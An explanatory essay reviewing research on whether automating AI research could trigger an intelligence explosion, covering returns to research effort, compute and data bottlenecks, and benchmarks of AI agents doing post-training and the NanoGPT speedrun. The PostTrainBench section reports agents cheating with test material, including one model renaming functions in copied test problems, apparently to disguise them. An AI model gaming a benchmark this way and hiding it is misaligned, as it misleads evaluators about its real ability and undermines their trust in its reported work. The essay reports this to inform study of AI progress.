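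If λ were zero, sceptics could no longer use the data to show that ideas are getting harder to find, because the extra researchers might never have mattered. An intelligence explosion also requires extra researchers to matter, so a λ of zero would weaken the case for one too. It seems very unlikely that research has no effect on productivity, so the sensible conclusion is that this is a poor measure of research effort.

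### Chess engines and other software

Software is closer to AI research, and chess provides the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured efficiency by converting rating gains into the increases in computing speed that would have produced them, with about 99 points counting as a doubling.

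From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but this method requires steady growth, and growth wasn't steady. For example, efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows for jumps and uses the timing of 255 changes in strength. Their estimate of the return was 0.83, below the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

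The lower estimate is also uncertain. Developers may run more tests when they see a promising idea, so some of the apparent effect of effort on progress may arise because they put in more effort when they expect progress. The range includes 1, so we can't tell from the data whether fully automated work on Stockfish would speed up or slow down.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, and they measured the effort put into each by counting the people who wrote papers on it. They combined these figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions to get the ranges in the table.

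| Field | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Every central estimate is above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes returns below 1, and the evidence behind the SAT solver estimate is weak. Its rate of progress comes from combining a remark in another paper, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law. Measuring effort by counting authors also gives a student's only paper the same weight as a career of full-time work.

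### Estimates for AI

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI research is above the border. They compared how fast software efficiency and research inputs had grown in several fields, and concluded that the feedback from automation could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the range of their estimates of the return as 1 to 4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate a return of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, and 1.3 for computer vision. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.5.

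Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several rely on the same few estimates of how fast language models have become more efficient and how fast the leading companies have hired. An error in those shared inputs would affect every estimate that uses them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Both halves of the ratio are uncertain. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency:

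- The computation needed to answer graduate-level science questions at a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, judging by the prices of openly available models.
- The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months.
- The computation needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months.
- Improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale added up to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years.

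Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing each measure by that growth gives returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The low figure comes from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most of the past gain in training efficiency appears only in very large training runs. If so, some of the apparent improvement in software was useful only with more chips, and might not continue if the number of chips were fixed.

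Staff numbers are also a rough measure of effort, because they include people who do no research and leave out the chips used for experiments. If efficiency triples in a year when staff double and chips for experiments grow 3.3-fold, the return is 1.6 when effort is measured by staff alone. Including chips lowers it to 1.2 if staff and chips each account for half of research spending. Companies publish little about how they divide that spending.

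### The odds of a short burst

The return determines whether growth keeps speeding up, but a large burst of progress can happen even if the return is below 1. Suppose efficiency normally doubles every eight months, and full automation suddenly makes research five times as fast. The next doubling takes 1.6 months. If each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, efficiency still doubles almost six times in a year, which would normally take nearly four years.

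In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of such a burst. They put the return between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and allowed for a sudden speed-up at the start and a ceiling on efficiency. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI could fully automate AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

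These odds are conditional on full automation and don't cover when it will happen. They come from running judgements about uncertain inputs through a model, so the difference between 60% and 50% means little. The gap between 60% and 20% is more informative. On these estimates, a burst worth several years is more likely than not, but one worth more than a decade is fairly unlikely.

### Feedback between sectors

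Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Models in which only AI software improves leave out this possible source of acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one raises the productivity of research in others.

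In a made-up example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1% improvement in either raises the pace of research in its own sector by 0.8% and in the other by 0.3%. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, because 0.8% is less than the 1% improvement that produced it. But if both sectors improve by 1%, the pace of research in each rises by 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so growth in both speeds up.

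Growth accelerates in the example only if the effects run both ways. If better chips do nothing for software research, growth does not accelerate, however much software improvements help chip design. For any number of sectors, the effects form a square table with a row and a column for each sector. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This is the factor by which the whole network multiplies a small improvement that has spread through it. In the example it is 1.1.

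More capable AI can also create an economic feedback loop by raising output, since companies or the economy as a whole can spend the proceeds on chips, data and further research. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. So a return below 1 in software rules out acceleration from software alone, but growth could still become explosive with the other loops included.

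A simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress produced a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated, along with only 5% of research in other sectors. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and the investment feedback loop takes time because companies have to raise funds and build chip plants. Ord's theorem shows that a singularity would also require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the feedback loops reinforce each other than that a singularity would occur within six years.

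### Two conditions instead of one

Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli tried to measure whether AI is taking over tasks that quickly. He objects that the usual models treat many weak researchers as equal to one good one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

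In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many different tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all. Progress has to both reduce the compute AI needs for the tasks it can do and extend it to more tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If AI only takes on more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. With fixed chips and a fixed staff, research accelerates only if both kinds of progress have a return above 1.

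The return of 1.07 is for cheaper AI. To estimate the return for AI's spread to new tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and assumed that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He also adjusted for additional computing power, which accounted for more than half the growth in time horizons. He estimated a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2.

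That figure warrants more caution than the range suggests, because METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and they aren't a sample of researchers' everyday work. Deciding which experiment to run might take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a programming task that takes the expert a day.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the figure depends on which ranges he chose. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

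Tadepalli's model leaves out two factors with opposite effects. The first is the supply of chips for experiments, though a shortage could hold research back. The second, except as a gain in efficiency, is the possibility that AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

So far the question has been what would happen under full or steadily increasing automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI already speeds up research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, stop growing. In their model, this happens if

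return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the factors gives the further improvement in algorithms that results from a small initial one, as better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms.

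Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research of 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They define capability as e raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives an elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency of about 6.5. This means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They inferred this from the effect of extra training computation, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

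Nobody has a good measurement of the remaining factor, which is how much research effort rises with capability. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 = 1, acceleration sustains itself if one ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. Using a different capability scale wouldn't affect the result, because the changes to the last two factors would cancel.

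To see where AI companies stand, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which is well below 15%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain. (These percentages compound continuously, which is why 15% a point comes to twelvefold and not nine- or tenfold.)

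The loop can still speed up progress a great deal below the threshold. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by almost half. If companies keep adding researchers and chips for experiments at a steady rate, the model implies that efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, even with no growth in training computation. The acceleration would level off at this higher growth rate, and it would stop if the companies stopped expanding.

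### How firm the result is

The threshold moves a lot if the return to research is something other than 1.

| Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Speed-up needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 60-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.4 | 11% | 6-fold |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.7-fold |

At a return of 1.4, the reported fourfold gain is still too small to make acceleration self-sustaining. It would be enough if the return were above about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.9 for language models. Ho has also estimated that efficiency improves tenfold a year when one counts every stage of making a model. That would imply a return of about 2.1 if research effort only triples each year. So the conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining depends on how efficiency is measured, which is also the main uncertainty in Tadepalli's model.

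But the fourfold figure is self-reported and probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% a point. The fourfold figure also covers only people's own work, and research needs chips as well. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a true fourfold gain for the staff would raise total effort by about 60%, or 3% a point. At that rate, even a return of 2.1 would leave the loop far short of the threshold.

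Research budgets provide a way to check this without relying on self-reported productivity. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the share they spend on an input shows how much more of it would add to research. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older estimates of how far a more capable model can replace additional runs of a weaker one. On those estimates, companies would need to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

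The strongest reason to doubt the result is that it averages over a period in which AI improved enormously. Cunningham and colleagues think the response to each extra point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent response would be about 17% a point, just above the threshold. With the more modest twofold gain, it would be 9%. The evidence therefore suggests the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but an average over the past two years could easily fail to show when that changes.

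An experiment would help more than more surveys would. A company could give randomly chosen teams a newer model while the others kept the old one, then compare how much the two groups' algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

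Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up improvement in only some of AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help it produce things of value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could become much better at making training runs cheaper while improving far more slowly at managing a building site or treating patients.

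They expect narrow acceleration to come first, in tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a program and keep the ones that make it run faster. Answers in mathematics and much of programming can also be checked quickly, so narrow acceleration could include solutions to famous problems. AI systems get far fewer chances to practise work that depends on scarce data or on results that take months to arrive. In the model, broad capabilities then accelerate only if better algorithms keep helping them enough. If each gain in efficiency does less for broad capabilities than the last, algorithms can improve faster and faster without economic growth speeding up.

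The loop might also cover too few parts of AI development to sustain itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can take the total past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress looks self-sustaining for a while, then slows as the other process comes to account for most of the computation.

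The separation isn't permanent, as the authors acknowledge. A system that only searches for better algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples, which could help in the fields where data are scarce. Until that happens, a company's own research could accelerate for some time with little effect on most other people's work.

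## Limits from computing power, experiments and data

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, which takes chips, time and possibly new data. Most of the estimates so far leave this out, because they treat a doubling of AI researchers as a doubling of research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

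### A laboratory with two inputs

Suppose a laboratory's progress depends equally on researchers and computing power, and the laboratory adds AI researchers but no chips. How much it gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table uses economists' standard formula to show how many times faster progress becomes.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | A million times | Top speed |
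|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, researchers can replace chips, for instance by planning so well that they need fewer experiments. If it is below 1, the laboratory needs both, and the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

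The first four rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times as many researchers, but by a factor of about 45,000 with a million times as many. This matters because economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out.

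Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the elasticity affects whether better software alone could drive an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as in Jones's model. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually limits research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, even a fixed staff of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

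At exactly 1, the feedback still operates but is weaker. Ho and Whitfill put computing power at about two-thirds of research spending, which would cut the return from adding AI researchers alone to a third of its value. Their estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.6, well below the border.

### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The elasticity is above 1 if computing power per researcher rises by more than 1% whenever researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing.

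With computing power measured in plain calculations, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace chips. Another version measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in economic theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

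Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of large experiments, so the estimate of −0.10 comes almost entirely from changes in staff numbers. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1.

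The assumed ratio also fits badly with evidence on spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs' share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax.

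So everything else cost OpenAI about nine times as much as the final runs, not a third as much. This ratio compares spending, and it would be lower for computation because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. The mismatch would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The OpenAI figure is also rough. Epoch AI derived it from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years.

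Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them worth the money at current prices and staffing levels, but it doesn't show how well a thousand times as many researchers could do with the same chips.

### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought argues that AI systems doing research could make fairly good progress with limited computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, stop failing ones early and remove waste from their code. The economists' estimates describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems might also be cleverer and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

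A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number, because the largest models grow more capable too. Forethought replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This reply works only if the improvement came from research and not from the larger runs.

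Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which is less favourable to an explosion than the value of 1 that Eth and Davidson assumed. The top speed of progress would then be at least 32 times the present one, so chips would become a serious constraint only late in the process. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. This estimate is a judgement, though its low end already allows for a serious bottleneck.

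*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence that small experiments are enough. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. By his estimates, researchers could have developed half of them with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team who found that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Both findings can be true, because the innovations that needed little computing power may account for only a small share of the progress.

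Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. That would avoid having to infer the elasticity from wages and rental prices.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The benefit of an innovation can also depend on how much computing power a company has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with and without the main innovations, the innovations together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

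Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Measured in doublings, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from a later rule for growing a model and its training data in equal proportion. Both help more as training runs get larger. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters, and the exact figures are sensitive to how well LSTMs scale.

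Some of the past progress credited to better algorithms therefore came from using more computing power. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards would still have increased its advantage over the LSTM every year by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve when compared with ordinary Transformers.

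If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop growing too. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if computing power had stayed fixed at a small amount, compared with about every 7 months with computing power growing as it did. Slowing measured progress by that much would cut a return to research of 1.9 to about 1, the border between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. Even at the slower rate, most of the progress came from the Transformer, and nobody can count on another discovery of that size.

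One reply is that researchers looked for algorithms of this kind because they expected more chips every year. Patel and Han (2026) lend this some support in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They think better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, because they kept the runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would plausibly look for other kinds of improvement, but the historical record doesn't show how much they would find. The reply weakens the evidence against an intelligence explosion but doesn't add evidence for one.

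Dependence on scale could even help an intelligence explosion. Forethought notes that larger computers may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and that AI researchers starting with today's chips might find many that were useless on the machines of 2017. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that such algorithms can look unpromising in small experiments, so small experiments may not be enough to find them.

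### Data and retraining

People usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain, and much of that improvement may come from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Alibaba's model Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, and credits Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed at the abilities people test.

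AI companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also build copies of websites for AI agents to practise on. Millidge suspects systems that need so much prepared material still lack something essential to learning. He thinks preparing such material for every human skill would be extremely slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

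Millidge admitted he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing his view by training old and new designs on old and new data with equal computing power. Patel and Han ran a similar test with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. This supports Millidge, but the models tested used less than a millionth of the computing power of leading ones. Patel and Han think careful selection of data may matter less for large models. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from selecting within a fixed collection are limited.

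AI could do much of this work itself. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error, training a model on each version and checking the result. Every trial uses chips, though, so this partly replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of computing power. AI systems can also design training tasks for their successors, such as programming problems with tests for the answers. This works best where a computer can do the checking, and it can't reveal how patients will respond to an untested drug. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argued more generally, against Bostrom, that a system can use its data more intelligently by thinking but can't collect new data without interacting with the world.

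Even with enough data, a company usually has to train a new model before a better algorithm can make its AI researchers more intelligent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. If efficiency doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

Suppose a training run takes four months, each new model promptly finds a way to double efficiency, and the company divides the benefit between better models and shorter runs. Training times might then fall from 4 months to 2.8, 2, 1.4 and so on. The total would stay under 14 months, however many runs there were. So retraining delays an explosion but doesn't stop it, even if Ord's minimum generation time rules out infinite growth.

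### Kelly's slow experiments

Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism* that solving problems takes more than intelligence. He says nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but he expects no instant discoveries.

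Choosing experiments better would speed up research a good deal. Suppose a drug trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works. Finding a drug by testing candidates one after another would take 50 years on average. If AI chose so well that half the candidates worked, it would take ten years. Testing many at once could bring this down to five years, but no lower, because each trial would still take five years.

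Simulation can replace some experiments, though Kelly replies that scientists still have to check simulations against real processes, which run at their own pace. Protein folding, one of the problems in the singularity scenario he mocks, offers evidence for both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict a protein's shape far faster than a laboratory can determine it, but DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades.

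*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research as a combination of thought and physical work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of 0.7 on thought. In this model, a thousandfold increase in thought, with laboratories unchanged, raises research effort about 126-fold. If the elasticity were 0.71 instead, the increase would be only about 14-fold, and no amount of thought could raise research effort more than about 20-fold. The weight of 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which includes pay for people who do physical work, so it probably overstates the role of thought.

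Kelly's argument applies much better to medicine and physics than to AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Faster chips and better code speed up those experiments, but they don't speed up a cell's metabolism. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside computers while cures for diseases still took years to develop.

### Stopping an explosion or delaying it

If AI progress strictly requires large experiments, software alone could not produce an explosion, because the supply of chips would limit the pace. An elasticity only slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress before that limit took hold. In either case, progress would continue as companies bought more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

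Growth in computing power may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the industry's investment at nearly $1 trillion a year and says that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, time horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight. AI that helped to build chip plants could later speed up progress again, but over years rather than weeks.

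A shortage of data would stop rapid progress in fields that need new observations, until somebody made those observations. It would slow mathematics and programming much less, so it might not prevent the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

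## Experiments on AI agents doing AI research

Shortages of chips and data matter most if AI systems can do AI research. To test whether they can, researchers usually give an AI agent a research task from the field and compare its result with what people achieved. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep working for hours. Agents now do well when a computer can score the result, but they have done badly when a person has to judge whether a finding is right and worth having.

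### PostTrainBench

A freshly trained language model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through a further stage called post-training, for example by training it on good answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training without human help. An agent gets a small model fresh from its initial training, one test to improve it on, web access, one H100 chip and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. Pairing each of four models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks. The tests include school arithmetic, competition mathematics, medical dialogue and function calling, which means writing correctly formed commands for other software.

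Only the small model is scored, so the agent's knowledge of arithmetic or medicine counts only if the agent teaches it to the small model. The human-made baseline is the official version of each small model, which its developer post-trained. Rank and colleagues weight the seven tests so that closing the whole gap between the raw model and the official one counts equally on each. The later scores in the table come from *Import AI 468*, an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

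| What did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (raw models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the Locus software (August 2026) | 44.7% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

In less than a year, agents went from closing about 5% of the gap to closing about 85% of it. The early part of that rise was easier than it looks. Raw models often fail because they give the answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected that fixing this would raise the score to about 30%. Raw models score 18.1% when shown a few worked examples, with no training, which is better than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 achieved in ten hours. About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from function calling and a multiple-choice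 science test, and on the science test it raised the average only from 8.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would score. The rise from 23.2% to 44.7% is more impressive, because formatting can't explain most of it.

Comparing the agents with the developers is unfair to both. Official post-training takes thousands of hours of chip time, far more than the agents had, but the official model has to be good at everything, while an agent's model only has to pass one test. One agent raised Google's Gemma model to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version, which is less surprising given that Google was building a general assistant.

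People also contributed a good deal to the top score. Locus, software that the start-up Intology built around other companies' models, added over ten points to what Opus 5 scored alone. Clark quotes Intology as saying that the benchmark's creators verified the result. On its own variant of the test, with more than 4,000 hours of chip time, Intology reports 51.6% and says its models together beat the official version of one small model. The variant removes the agents' main handicap, but it still compares several specialised models with one general one.

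Agents mostly applied known methods. In the original tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and spent its time on the data and settings. Developers now build agents specifically for this job, as in *TrainExplorer* (2026). *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of similar tasks for training the agent's own model in this skill. Scores on PostTrainBench could therefore rise faster than agents' general research ability.

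Some agents cheated by using test material. Rank and colleagues had another language model check for violations, and it flagged 23 runs from five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of its 84 runs flagged, and in one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to disguise them. Flagged runs get the raw model's score, so the table should be roughly right if the checker is reliable. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flagged runs.

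### Speeding up NanoGPT

PostTrainBench has easy gains available because the agents start with base models. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) used a problem that people had already worked on extensively, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

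METR estimated what it called the expenditure horizon, the amount one can spend on an agent before a person would have achieved more for the same money. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their records took about 24 hours each and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%. After adding rough estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

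Six AI models then started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had five days, 32 chips and a budget of about $10,000. METR reran the claimed improvements many times and found that those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1%, a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, a horizon of $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

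The dollar figures are very rough. The agents' costs include their experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of most bills, while the human costs leave out chips. The human estimate also leaves out most background thinking, and one contributor estimated that he did about 500 hours of it over the year. The horizon of Opus 4.8 is $14,400 if people need $10,000 for each 1%, and $120 if they need only $1,000. The ranking of the models changes much less. METR had no results for the newest generation of models, which could change the findings, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

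The contest's maintainer would have accepted ideas worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a few of them, including a better way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timings, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". According to an earlier note by METR (2026), AI agents had already set four of the contest's recent records by April 2026, so they can compete here, though they don't yet get very far alone.

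Even if $300 spent on an agent achieves more than $300 spent on a person, ten agents won't necessarily achieve ten times as much as one. METR compares the problem to picking apples. Agents pick the low ones quickly, but ten agents can reach no higher than one, so they end up going after the same apples. This weakens the models of an intelligence explosion, because their values for λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, come from human researchers, who differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

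METR's data on people are more favourable to an intelligence explosion. Making training 1% faster took about as much work when it lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half, so ideas did not get noticeably harder to find as training speed doubled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

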